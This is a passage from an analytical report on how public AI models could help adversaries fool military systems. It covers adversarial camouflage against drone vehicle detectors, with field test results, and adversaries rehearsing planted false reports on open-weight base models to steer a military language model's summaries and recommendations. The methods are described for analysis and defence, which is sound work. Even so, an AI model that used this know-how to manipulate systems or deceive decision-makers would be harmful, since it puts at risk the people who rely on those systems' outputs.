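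An attacker can also prepare for fine-tuning by retraining several copies of the public model on aerial photographs of its own vehicles. None of the copies would match the enemy's model exactly, but the attacker could use them to measure how quickly each pattern loses its effect as the weights change. Defensive research already considers such attackers; *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), for example, assumes one whose alterations still work after fine-tuning.

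### The military detector that nobody has tested in public

None of the experiments described here attacked a military detector whose developers had fully fine-tuned a public backbone on private footage. Most of the targets were classifiers, which differ from detectors in ways that could help either the attacker or the defender.

A classifier turns the whole picture into one list of features, while a detector keeps separate features for many positions and decides at each one whether there is an object. Noise spread over the whole picture can disturb all of these features, but a patch on a truck's roof mainly affects those near the truck. That might be enough, since those are the features that reveal the truck. A detector can also combine features from several layers of the backbone, so the attacker may have to disturb more than one layer. But a public YOLO download contains the layers that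 find objects as well as the backbone, which gives the attacker more of the target to study. Zheng and colleagues include detection among the tasks their attack is meant to cover, but a high average over collections of pictures doesn't show how well the attack works on small vehicles seen from the air.

The studies also use a looser definition of success than an army would. An attack succeeds if a classifier labels a tank as a truck, but a drone that makes the same mistake may still dive on the vehicle. To hide something, the attacker has to make the detector report nothing at all. A method that only pushes the features away from their original values won't necessarily do this, since the detector might still produce a box with the wrong label. A method like that of Lei and colleagues could instead push them towards the features of an empty field, which would be worth trying on a detector.

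A useful test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could fully fine-tune a public detector on aerial footage that the attacking team never receives, and give that team the public weights. They would then compare the share of vehicles that the detector misses with four kinds of patch:

- one made on the public weights that the developers started from
- one made on a different public detector
- one made on the finished detector itself, with full knowledge
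- one with a random pattern of the same size and colours

The gap between the first two would show how much the developers gave away by starting from that download. The third would show the most that any attacker could achieve, and the fourth would show how much of the effect comes from just covering part of the vehicle. The researchers could repeat the test after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training pictures to find out how much private footage an army needs before the public weights stop being a useful guide. Armies with such footage could run this test on their own detectors now, but they would have good reason not to publish the results.

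## What does an open-weight language model reveal about its military version?

A military language model summarises reports, answers questions about doctrine and drafts options for a commander. An adversary can influence it mainly through the text it is given, such as a false social media post or a radio message meant to be intercepted. *Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, mentions that Primer, an American contractor, has advertised software that automatically writes targeting reports from open-source intelligence. An adversary's text could reach this software because open-source intelligence includes material that anyone can publish.

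Other systems are harder for an adversary to reach. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who complained that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work, couldn't run inside an email inbox. A planted email therefore reaches the platform's model only if somebody pastes it in. But adversaries will probably have more ways to reach military systems in the future. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a growing role for AI in general in American decision support and intelligence analysis.

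The adversary's aim also differs from its aim against a vision model, which is to make a detector misidentify an object such as a truck. A language model's summary can help the adversary even if every sentence in it is true, for example by opening with the wrong report. To cause this, the adversary has to predict how the model will handle a text. If it has the same base model, it can feed in a report it plans to plant and see how prominently the summary features that report, or which option the model then ranks first.

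### Rehearsing a planted report

Suppose an army wants its enemy to move troops north, away from the real attack. The army mixes a false report with real ones, gives them to its own copy of the enemy's base model and asks it to choose among three options. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the army asks 100 times. In this example, with invented numbers, the model chooses "reinforce the north" 70 times, "wait" 20 times and "reinforce the south" 10 times.

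Write p_i for the probability that the public model ranks option i first, and q_i for the same probability in the enemy's version. The army bets on the option that its own copy favours, and the chance that it is right is

$$q_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad k=\arg\max_i\,p_i .$$

If the two models are identical, the army's prediction will be right about 70 percent of the time. More rehearsals would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't make the enemy's model more predictable. If military training has shifted the split among the enemy model's choices to 50, 40 and 10 percent, the army will be right only half the time while still expecting to be right 70 percent of the time.

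Often the army can manage with less, since it may only want to choose between two drafts of the false report. Suppose draft A produces "north" 70 percent of the time on the public copy and draft B 40 percent, while on the enemy's version they produce it 50 and 30 percent of the time. Both estimates are too high, but the army still picks the better draft. As with vision models, knowing the base model helps only as far as practising on it gives better results than practising on some other model.

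### How closely a fine-tuned model follows its base

In the Stemma experiments, which tested a way to trace a model's origin, Zhang and colleagues gave 40 randomly chosen exam questions, each with four possible answers, to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version (fine-tuned to follow requests) and a smaller, separately trained Qwen model. The instruction-tuned version gave the same answer as the base model to 32 questions, and the separately trained model did so for 21. An adversary with the base model could therefore have predicted 80 percent of the tuned version's answers. The separately trained model's 53 percent is a rough guide to how well an unrelated model would have done.

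Forty questions is a small sample, and capable models agree on many questions because both know the answer. An adversary needs the base model only to predict mistakes and answers to questions of judgement, which have no correct answer. The gap was much wider on the questions that the researchers had picked for tracing, all of which the base got wrong. Their choice of questions explains part of that. But they also looked for questions on which the base strongly preferred its wrong answer, and an adversary could do something similar by relying on predictions only where the public model's preference is strong.

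In the next-word comparisons by Nikolić and colleagues, the true base was the closest match to a fine-tuned model in 93 percent of cases in one collection of models and 89 percent in another. This is encouraging for an adversary, but the researchers warn that heavy fine-tuning on large and varied data can remove much of the resemblance. The base can then be a poor guide to the fine-tuned model even if it is still the closest match.

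A model's habits of judgement matter more to an adversary than its exam answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases that resemble human ones. To test for one of these, anchoring, the researchers asked a model what share of something to allocate, in some cases after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The model is anchored if its answer is higher when the question mentions 74. An adversary could plant a report containing such a number to influence the model's answer.

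The table gives scores for three biases in two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, before and after their usual instruction tuning. Each score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic bias. The certainty effect is a preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
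| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

An adversary who rehearsed on the raw base models would have seen almost none of these biases. Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on the other's instruction data as well, and repeated the training with three random seeds. Across all 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama and Mistral fine-tuned by others.

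If this holds for military models, an adversary should fine-tune its own copy of the public base model before rehearsing, and it doesn't need the other side's exact data to do so. But both of the main test models are old and small, and the tuning data was general rather than military.

Suitable military text is easy to find. *SALUTE* (2026), from Korea University, describes a defence language model trained on openly available American doctrine, government documents and a decade of defence news. An adversary could train its own copy of a base model on similar text. The *SALUTE* model also kept competitive general abilities. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French project that adapted Mistral-7B-Instruct to defence, reports general abilities as good as before or better. These results suggest that training on military text needn't erase what the base model had learned. They don't show that the adapted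 model gives the same answers as its base, since two models with equal scores can fail on different questions.

### How well an unrelated model would do

Language models tend to make the same errors even without a common base. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent by chance. Sharing an architecture raised the rate by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer by about 7. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

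An adversary with any strong model can therefore predict some of another strong model's errors. The predictions can be much more accurate if one model was built from the other. In a second set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent by chance. Two Llama models did so 97 percent of the time. One of them seems to be the other with image reading added, which may be a smaller change than military training.

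Kim and colleagues also ran a test that looks more like staff work, in which 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs. They measured each model's error by subtracting a human's rating from the model's, then compared the errors across models. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, and it was only slightly higher for models from the same company. The figure probably overstates the similarity, because an odd rating by the human makes every model appear to err in the same direction. But it suggests that an adversary trying to predict how a model would rank options might not lose much accuracy by using a different company's model.

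### One crisis, many answers

Even a single model may answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five commercial models a war game about a US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Each model had to advise the American president in its own words. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt, scored how much each pair differed in meaning, and repeated this 20 times per model.

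A score of 0 means that two texts are identical, and 1 usually means that they are unrelated. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, reordering the text gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or higher as a real difference in meaning, and all five models scored above that.

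Two answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73 for inconsistency. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second advised spending $200 million to speed up automated defences for the fleet and allowing crews to use flares or sound cannons. An adversary who had rehearsed once and seen the first answer would have been badly misled. Yet both answers also advised going to the United Nations, talking to the other side and strengthening the same naval task force. Because the score compares whole texts, it can be high even when the answers agree on the one point the adversary cares about. An adversary who rehearsed many times would see which advice recurs.

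The answers also varied less, and so were easier to predict, when the researchers asked for a response to a specific incident in which an American ship had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers suggest that a narrower question leaves fewer reasonable choices. An adversary can exploit this by staging the incident itself.

Turning down the models' randomness made their answers more alike but still inconsistent. When the researchers set it to zero for the four OpenAI models and reworded the prompt 20 times without changing its meaning, the answers still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. An adversary who doesn't know how enemy officers phrase their requests would face at least this much uncertainty.

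Shrivastava and colleagues tested models as sold in 2024 and note that fine-tuned ones might behave differently. None of the experiments described here tests whether an adversary can predict a fielded military system. They show that fine-tuned models resemble their base models and that crisis advice varies from one run to the next. How much the resemblance would help an adversary predict real staff work is a matter of judgement. It seems likely to help an adversary choose between drafts of a planted report, and much less likely to reveal what a commander will read on a particular morning.

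### More ways into a military system

*Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, argues that commercial foundation models give adversaries more ways into military systems and the networks around them. An adversary can write inputs that make the model err or ignore its restrictions. It can also plant material on websites from which developers collect training text, or influence the workers who label data and rate the model's answers. Armed forces normally require traceability, a record of where every part of a system came from. A company that trains on a large part of the web can't provide such a record and so, the paper argues, can't give the security guarantees the military usually demands. The paper cites the US Navy's chief information officer, who advised against commercial models for operational use.

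Most of these dangers involve tampering with a model before the military adopts it. Only the hostile inputs depend on what an adversary can learn by studying a public model. Their success seems to depend partly on the choice of base model. In *One Leak Away* (December 2025), Tan, Wen and colleagues found that hostile inputs prepared on a public base model carried over best to models fine-tuned from it. Khlaaf and her co-authors make the very strong claim that attackers can always construct inputs that work on every existing foundation model. If that were so, hiding which base a military uses would not protect its model from hostile inputs.

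Khlaaf and her co-authors also think that withholding a model's weights achieves little. In their view, the commercial models beneath military ones are within public reach whether open or closed, because an adversary can query a closed model and use the answers to recover training data or build an imitation. They are partly right, since anyone with an account can rehearse attacks on a closed commercial model. But *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a study they cite, describes extracting only part of a model, which is much less than an open release provides.

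If the armed forces built a model only for themselves, an adversary would have no public copy to study. Researchers recommend looking into this option, but warn that the model would still be inaccurate and that an adversary who could observe its answers could still extract information from it.

### Open, closed and military-tuned models

Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026) that American military advantage now rests on commercial frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, and that rivals can copy their abilities through distillation. This means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only the teacher's outputs, so closed weights don't prevent it. Elbaum cites Anthropic's accusation that Chinese laboratories had used thousands of fraudulent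 accounts to make millions of requests to its Claude models. The Pentagon runs its copies on isolated classified networks, but these don't protect the version that the public can buy.

Elbaum worries that China will catch up, not that it will predict an American system's output. He notes that on one public ranking the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. But a student model learns by reproducing its teacher's answers, so it may also be a fairly good stand-in for the teacher in rehearsals. Its owner can run it privately and as often as they like, which a closed teacher doesn't allow.

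Vincent reports that by September 2026 Pentagon officials were also using versions of frontier models tuned for government on GenAI.mil, but doesn't say how the suppliers had tuned them. If the tuning mainly changed which requests the models refuse, an adversary might learn quite a lot by rehearsing on the commercial versions. If it involved large amounts of classified material, the commercial and government versions could differ a lot on the subjects that interest an adversary.

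| | Open-weight model | Closed model on general sale | Military-tuned version of a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an adversary run it? | Yes, on its own computers | Yes, through an account | No, only the commercial version |
| Can the adversary see the weights? | Yes | No | No |
| Might the developer notice the rehearsals? | No | Yes, in its usage records | Only those on the commercial version |
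| How long can the adversary keep using it? | Indefinitely | Until the company withdraws it | Not at all |

Among commercial and open-source components, an open-weight model is the most useful for rehearsal. An adversary can, unnoticed, control its randomness, retrain it on military text and keep a copy of the version the other side started from. With a closed model, asking thousands of questions about an invented attack on a particular front might reveal the plan to the provider. When a contractor such as EdgeRunner states which open model it started from, the adversary knows which one to use.

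The Pentagon has also stopped relying on one supplier. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, it had moved about 90 percent of its classified systems to other companies' models by September 2026, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because that model might fall behind. The change also helps secrecy, because an adversary no longer knows which model will read a planted report. This benefit may be modest, since Michael named ChatGPT and Grok as replacements and the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes.

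### The parts an adversary can't rehearse

The best argument against rehearsal is that the model is only one of several things that shape an answer. An assistant usually works with standing instructions from its developers. It may also use retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and puts them before the model along with the user's request. In symbols, an answer y to a text x is a random draw

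$$y\sim M_w\big(s,\,R(x),\,x\big),$$

where M_w is the model with its weights w, s stands for the instructions and R(x) for the retrieved documents. The adversary wrote part of x and knows w roughly, but s and R(x) are private. If the model can also use tools, such as a database of unit positions, their results enter as well. A false report of tanks in the north may have no effect if that morning's satellite analysis, which the adversary has never seen, shows empty fields.

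Elbaum sees private data as the Pentagon's main remaining advantage. Once rivals have models of similar quality, he argues, a military system's advantage lies in how specific and fresh its data is. He proposes feeding frontier models a constant supply of new data from the theatre of war to improve them, which would also quickly make an adversary's rehearsals out of date.

Some evidence points the other way. The Stemma team tested seven models in 11 set-ups each, varying the instructions, the model's assigned role, its randomness and whether it used retrieval. They could still identify 93.5 percent of the related pairs while wrongly linking 1 percent of the unrelated ones. The base model's influence therefore persists through ordinary changes of set-up. But the test used questions chosen because the base model strongly favoured particular answers to them, and it measured only whether two models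 were related, not how much a retrieved document changed an answer on that document's subject.

In their war game, Shrivastava and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero and varied the crisis, the model's role and the country it advised. The answers differed about as much as they had under a fairly high level of randomness, even after the researchers masked the countries' names. The crises weren't identical, so some of the variation may have been sensible. Still, an adversary that guesses the instructions wrongly could lose much of the benefit of having the right weights.

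The importance of the components an adversary can't see probably depends on the task. A summary of a single report draws mostly on that report, so the public base model may be enough to predict it well, but a ranking of options also draws on the commander's orders, the state of the supplies and everything else in the files. Tools also make the military version harder to predict, though not yet in every system. One official told Vincent that users of GenAI.mil couldn't build agents, which are programs in which a model carries out tasks with tools.

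## Does this knowledge work against real sensors in the field?

In almost all the vision experiments discussed above, the altered picture went into the model as a file. An army has to print or paint its pattern, put it on a vehicle, and wait for an enemy camera to film it from a height and in light the army can't choose. Knowing the enemy's model helps the army design the pattern, but much of what can go wrong happens afterwards.

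### RAND's Jeep

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested this by driving a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with buildings, dense foliage and open desert. A professional drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). On some runs the Jeep carried one or more printed patches, and the team also laid patches on the ground along its route.

They ran the video through three Faster R-CNN detectors, one trained on xView's satellite images, one on Cars Overhead with Context, and one on RAND's own drone images of a Humvee. The attacker knew everything about each detector.

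When the researchers added the patches digitally to pictures from the detectors' training collections, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. Outdoors, the patches worked only from low heights. In RAND's examples from 100 feet, they made the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, but above roughly that height the patterns were too small in the picture to have any effect. Even the effect at 100 feet might not protect a vehicle, because a drone that detects two trucks instead of one still has a target.

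The conditions were poor for the detectors too. None had a label for Jeeps, two were trained only on satellite images of towns and their surroundings, and the xView detector often classified the Jeep as a building. Without patches, they still located it in most frames. The team reports the 100-foot limit as an observation and does not give detection rates by height.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies, because the attacker needs a lot of knowledge and the attacks are hard to deliver. They also failed to reproduce some attacks from the literature, and suspect that researchers had published only their best examples.

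Public components weaken the first reason. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, consider it realistic for an attacker to have complete knowledge of a detector that comes from an open-source implementation. That assumption is too strong for a detector with private fine-tuning, but RAND's own five-attacker experiment had already suggested that an attacker can succeed with much less knowledge. Public components don't affect the second reason, because RAND's attacker already had the exact weights and the patches still failed above 100 feet. Whatever stopped them would also stop an adversary who had guessed the backbone correctly.

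### How many pixels the pattern gets

The number of pixels n across a pattern of width s, seen face-on from a distance R, is

$$n=\frac{W\,s}{2R\tan(\theta/2)},$$

where W is the width of the picture in pixels and θ is the camera's horizontal field of view. Suppose the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and the field of view is 70 degrees. A patch one metre wide then covers 45 pixels from 100 feet but only 11 from 400 feet. A vehicle four metres long covers 45 pixels from 400 feet, as many as the patch did from 100. There is therefore a range of heights from which a detector can find the vehicle while the pattern on it is a smear. A better camera moves this range further away without closing it.

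Zhang and colleagues imagine a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet, filming from as far as 250 kilometres away. They estimate that the pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field, so only a target that rarely moves could use one. This estimate seems too pessimistic about the attacker's chances. From 250 kilometres, the camera in the example would show the whole vehicle as a small fraction of a pixel. The aircraft would need a far longer lens to detect the vehicle, and that lens would also enlarge the pattern. The pattern covers the same share of the vehicle at any distance, so its success depends on how many pixels it needs compared with how many the detector needs.

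Attack drones come much closer than surveillance aircraft, but this may not help the vehicle, because a drone diving on a truck has already chosen its target by the time it gets within 100 feet.

The viewing angle further reduces a patch's effectiveness. To a drone camera pointed 20 degrees below horizontal, a flat patch on a roof appears squeezed to about a third of its length. RAND's team stresses that the side with the camera chooses the angle.

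### From the printer to the picture

Designers try to prepare a pattern for these losses in advance. Du and colleagues adapted a common method, which looks for the patch P that solves

$$\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_t\big[S_{\max}(t(x,P))\big]+\delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

Here S_max is the detector's highest objectness score, and t is a random change to x, the picture with the patch in it. The method averages over many such changes, which in Du and colleagues' version included resizing, rotation by up to 20 degrees, and shifts in brightness and contrast. NPS grows as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce, and TV grows with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The constants δ and γ weight these two penalties.

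Simulation prepares the patch only for the conditions its designer thought of. Woo and Lee, whose digital tests used the same kind of patch, list moving shadows and partial cover from trees or buildings among the effects they didn't test. The simulated conditions also leave out mud and dust, which are hard to keep off a truck.

Simulated bad weather hurt the detector more than it hurt the attack. In Woo and Lee's tests, snow, rain, fog and lighting changes cut the detector's mean average precision on unpatched cars from 56 to 34 percent. With a patch on the roof, the score was 6 percent in normal conditions and 7 percent with the weather effects.

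Woo and Lee conclude that including weather in the patch's design doesn't help, because patches designed that way reduced objectness scores less. But by their own precision figures, the detector did slightly worse against those patches in all six comparisons.

A pattern designed to fool one kind of sensor can fail completely against another. A thermal camera records heat, and the red squares on a printed sheet are about the same temperature as the green ones. Ink also has little effect on radar. A public model trained on images from the wrong kind of sensor would not help the pattern's designer.

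### Real cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues printed patches for real cars and filmed them from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. One design was a sheet of 1,189 by 841 millimetres on the roof. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The detector was a YOLOv3 model trained on the same public data as Woo and Lee's, and the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

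The table shows how much of the normal objectness score remained at the side street. Woo and Lee reproduce these results and credit them to Du and colleagues.

| Pattern and conditions | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch, parked in sun | 25% | 29% |
| Roof patch, parked in shade | 26% | 20% |
| Roof patch, moving | 34% | 29% |
| Strips on the ground, parked in sun | 43% | 75% |

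At the car park, roof patches left 51 and 75 percent of the detection score in sunlight and 21 percent in shade. Du and colleagues counted a car as detected if it scored at least 0.5. A car that normally scores 0.9 therefore goes undetected if the pattern leaves less than about 56 percent of its score, and nine of these eleven averages are below that. But each is an average over many frames, and in some of those frames the car probably scored high enough to be detected.

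Sixty metres is about 200 feet, twice the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. A sharper camera, a bigger patch or a weaker detector could explain the difference, so 100 feet isn't a general limit. Du and colleagues also designed each patch using hundreds of photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, an advantage RAND's attacker didn't have. An army could do this for a depot, but not for a truck that drives through changing country.

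In Woo and Lee's digital tests, the strips reduced objectness more than the roof patch did, but they did worse outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips depend on their exact position around the car, so small placement errors or a change of viewpoint spoil the effect. A patch on the roof moves with the car. An adversary who chose a design by testing it on a downloaded detector could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

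### Model cars and model weather

More recent physical tests on vehicles often use toy vehicles. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) put its printed patterns on 1:24 scale Audi models, and *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) used a 1:20 scale Chevrolet. Covering a toy is much cheaper than wrapping a full-size car, and researchers can photograph the toy from every side.

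*R-PGA* (2026) gives the clearest figures for lighting. It compares six camouflage design methods on a 1:24 model car, using about 1,200 photographs per method. The table shows the average precision of a YOLOv3 detector, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Camouflage method | Strong light | Normal light | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| DTA | 79% | 80% | 91% |
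| GCAC | 64% | 23% | 82% |
| GRAC | 61% | 45% | 82% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36% | 22% | 45% |
| ACTIVE | 35% | 24% | 40% |
| R-PGA | 30% | 18% | 36% |

Every method except DTA worked best in normal light, and all six were weakest in low light. GCAC nearly matched the best methods in normal light but was almost useless in low light, which an army that tested it only at midday would not have discovered. R-PGA's own method, which models how light falls on the surface, lost less effectiveness, but the detector's score still doubled from normal to low light.

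The camera in these tests was 20 to 50 centimetres from the model. For a full-size car, that corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres, much closer than RAND's drone at 100 feet or Du and colleagues' cameras. The results show how light affects a pattern that the camera can resolve well, but they provide little evidence of how the pattern would perform at the range from which a drone searches for targets.

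*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage hid the vehicle in every physical test, but this result also needs caution. The vehicle was a 3D-printed car 18 centimetres long with real scenes projected around it, and the researchers took so few pictures that they consider the standard precision score unreliable.

### A different detector behind the camera

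Changing the target model adds to these losses, by amounts that vary widely. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designed one camouflage to work on many detectors at once. On a 1:18 model car, it succeeded 66 to 73 percent of the time against three families of detectors. These rates were lower than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes didn't match the real ones, according to the paper. An attacker with such a pattern may not need to know which detector the enemy chose.

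*VFACamou* (2026), which designs patterned clothing to hide people, found larger differences. Its patterns succeeded 93 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN, 66 percent against YOLOv8, 56 percent against YOLOv9 and 40 percent against YOLOv3. An older method it tested, designed to fool YOLO models, succeeded against YOLOv9 about once in a thousand attempts. Newer methods may therefore make knowledge of the target model much less necessary.

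*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns made of flat-coloured cells, which look more like ordinary military camouflage. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, some small YOLO models lost much less precision than some large ones. This result would favour cheap drones, whose computers can run only small models. It also contradicts the earlier finding from artificial clouds that attacks transfer well from complex networks to simple ones.

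More delicate effects hardly transfer from one detector to another. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) tested patterns meant to make a car's driving software misjudge where another vehicle was. Patterns designed for one detector moved the vehicle's apparent position by at most 13 centimetres when tried on another. An attacker who wants to shift a vehicle's apparent position would need to know the target detector much better than an attacker who only wants to hide something.

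### Thirty looks a second

A detector that misses a vehicle in one frame gets another chance in the next. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even a patch with a 99 percent success rate would fail on average once every 3.3 seconds of video. If p is the success rate and r the number of independent looks per second, the average wait until the pattern fails is

$$T=\frac{1}{r(1-p)},$$

which is 1/(30 × 0.01), or 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second.

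The calculation assumes that each frame is an independent look, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. If the view changes enough to count as a new look only once a second, the same patch lasts 100 seconds. But a 99 percent success rate is a very generous assumption. A patch that succeeds 70 percent of the time, roughly the rate *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* reports for its model car, lasts 3.3 seconds even at one look per second.

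Software that processes the detector's output can help either side. A tracker can follow a truck through frames in which the detector misses it. But if the software waits for three detections in a row before reporting anything, to avoid false alarms, the 70 percent patch keeps the truck unreported for about 51 seconds on average. A drone that passes quickly over a road might never report it. An adversary can't find the three-detection rule in a public download.

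Human operators are a better safeguard against decoys than against camouflage. In RAND's scenario, people review only what the detectors have found, because there is too much video to watch in full. They can reject a decoy tank, but they don't see a vehicle that the detector missed. An operator who watches the whole video has a much better chance of spotting that vehicle, since a pattern that confuses a detector may be obvious to a person.

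### Striped trucks in Ukraine

Russian forces have tried conspicuous patterns like these. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, June 2026) describes pictures of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks covered in white stripes or swirling leaf shapes, in some cases down to the tyres. The pictures appeared as Ukraine was increasing drone attacks on supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*.

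The experts who spoke to RFE/RL explained how the paint could work without assuming that Russia knew anything about a particular model. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said it pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the pictures the detector learned from. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expected the paint to have an effect if the drone's training data didn't include the patterns. Any detector trained on ordinary green trucks could have this weakness.

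Stripes ignore the model's gradient, but they make up for this by changing a large part of the truck's surface as strongly as paint allows. A faint pattern that ignored the gradient would do little, as would a faint one computed on a surrogate model that agrees with the target only by chance. An adversary who knows the model could compute a pattern from its gradient and hope to get the same effect with a smaller or less obvious design.

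No published account of the striped trucks reports a measured effect or shows that anyone designed the stripes to defeat a known detector. Newdick thinks the paint might help while a drone is searching by itself, but notes that it makes trucks easier for people to see and may not work against infrared cameras. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), from a British defence think tank, lists similar uncertainties, including whether the paint itself changes the heat the truck gives off.

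The advantage may also be short-lived. Humphreys expects Ukraine to retrain its detectors on thousands of pictures of painted trucks, after which Russia could change the paint. Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that it was constantly adapting to new camouflage, but wouldn't give details. Newdick adds that drones could be trained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. An analyst in a Modern Ghana article warned that aggressive retraining could lead detectors to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

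The older cases also required no knowledge of the model. From about August 2023, Russia covered bombers with old tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. Her remark is evidence that the trick can work, but not that it saved a bomber. RFE/RL reports that Russia also painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. Designing these decoys requires only knowing what the real craft look like from above.

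### What crude methods achieve

In digital tests, Woo and Lee compared a computed pattern with a random one of the same size and position. The detector's mean average precision on cars without a pattern was 56 percent.

| Position | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20% | 6% |
| Three strips around the car | 27% | 7% |
| Two strips beside the car | 40% | 11% |

On the roof, the random pattern caused a drop of 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed one. Most of the loss therefore came from covering part of the car, which requires no knowledge of the model. Knowledge made more difference to objectness scores, which the random roof pattern lowered by 29 percent and the computed one by 73 percent. A vehicle commander with a tarpaulin can still get a good part of the benefit, and a tarpaulin that covers the whole truck might work better than either pattern.

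RAND found an even clearer case with sound. Its researchers altered recordings of Mandarin speakers and tested whether software could still identify the speaker. The software was correct 82 percent of the time on the original recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent after a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 percent when static was added, and 32 percent when the sampling rate was reduced. Reducing the sampling rate by just 10 percent had a significant effect and was unnoticeable to listeners.

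The comparison is somewhat unfair because the sophisticated attack was built to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues note that it succeeded every time against its intended target when the attacker could feed the file in directly. It stopped working when they played it aloud into a microphone and sent it by radio.

Crude methods such as radar reflectors also have limits. In RAND's radar simulation, reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect on the detector. Placing a reflector at the centre of each vehicle lowered the detector's score, but retraining brought it back to within one point of the original 57 percent. The researchers also warn that a bright spot on a radar image may prompt the other side to send a camera for a closer look.

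Public components may be useful to an adversary even if it never computes a gradient. An army can run a public detector on footage of its own vehicles and compare nets, tarpaulins and paint before it relies on any of them. Such a trial includes real light, mud and viewing angles, which are missing when a pattern is designed digitally. The army needs only a rough guess at the enemy's model, because a cover that hides the vehicle's whole shape probably works on most detectors. Guessing the model correctly would then give an army only a small advantage over one that guessed wrong.

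### No confirmed case

These accounts from Ukraine include no confirmed battlefield use of a pattern designed against a known model. In December 2025, Shaza Arif wrote in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, about adversarial attacks in connection with the wars involving Ukraine, India and Pakistan, and Iran and Israel. She treated such attacks as something that would complicate these conflicts if weaponised, but described no case in which that had happened.

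This silence is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An army with such a pattern would want to keep it secret, because the other side could retrain its detector after finding out. The army it fooled might not know, since a missed truck looks like empty road in the detector's report. Drones also fail to find or hit their targets for many ordinary reasons, such as jamming and bad weather. Even a photograph might not attract attention if the pattern looked like normal camouflage.

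Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that somebody has used such a pattern, and that the public would have heard of it in 30 percent of the cases where it had happened. The absence of reports then lowers the estimate only to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.7}{0.2\times0.7+0.8}\approx 15\ \text{percent}.$$

Both starting figures are invented, but the estimate changes little unless the chance of a public report is high. Armies may also have tried computed patterns and found that netting works better, and outsiders would not see that failure either.

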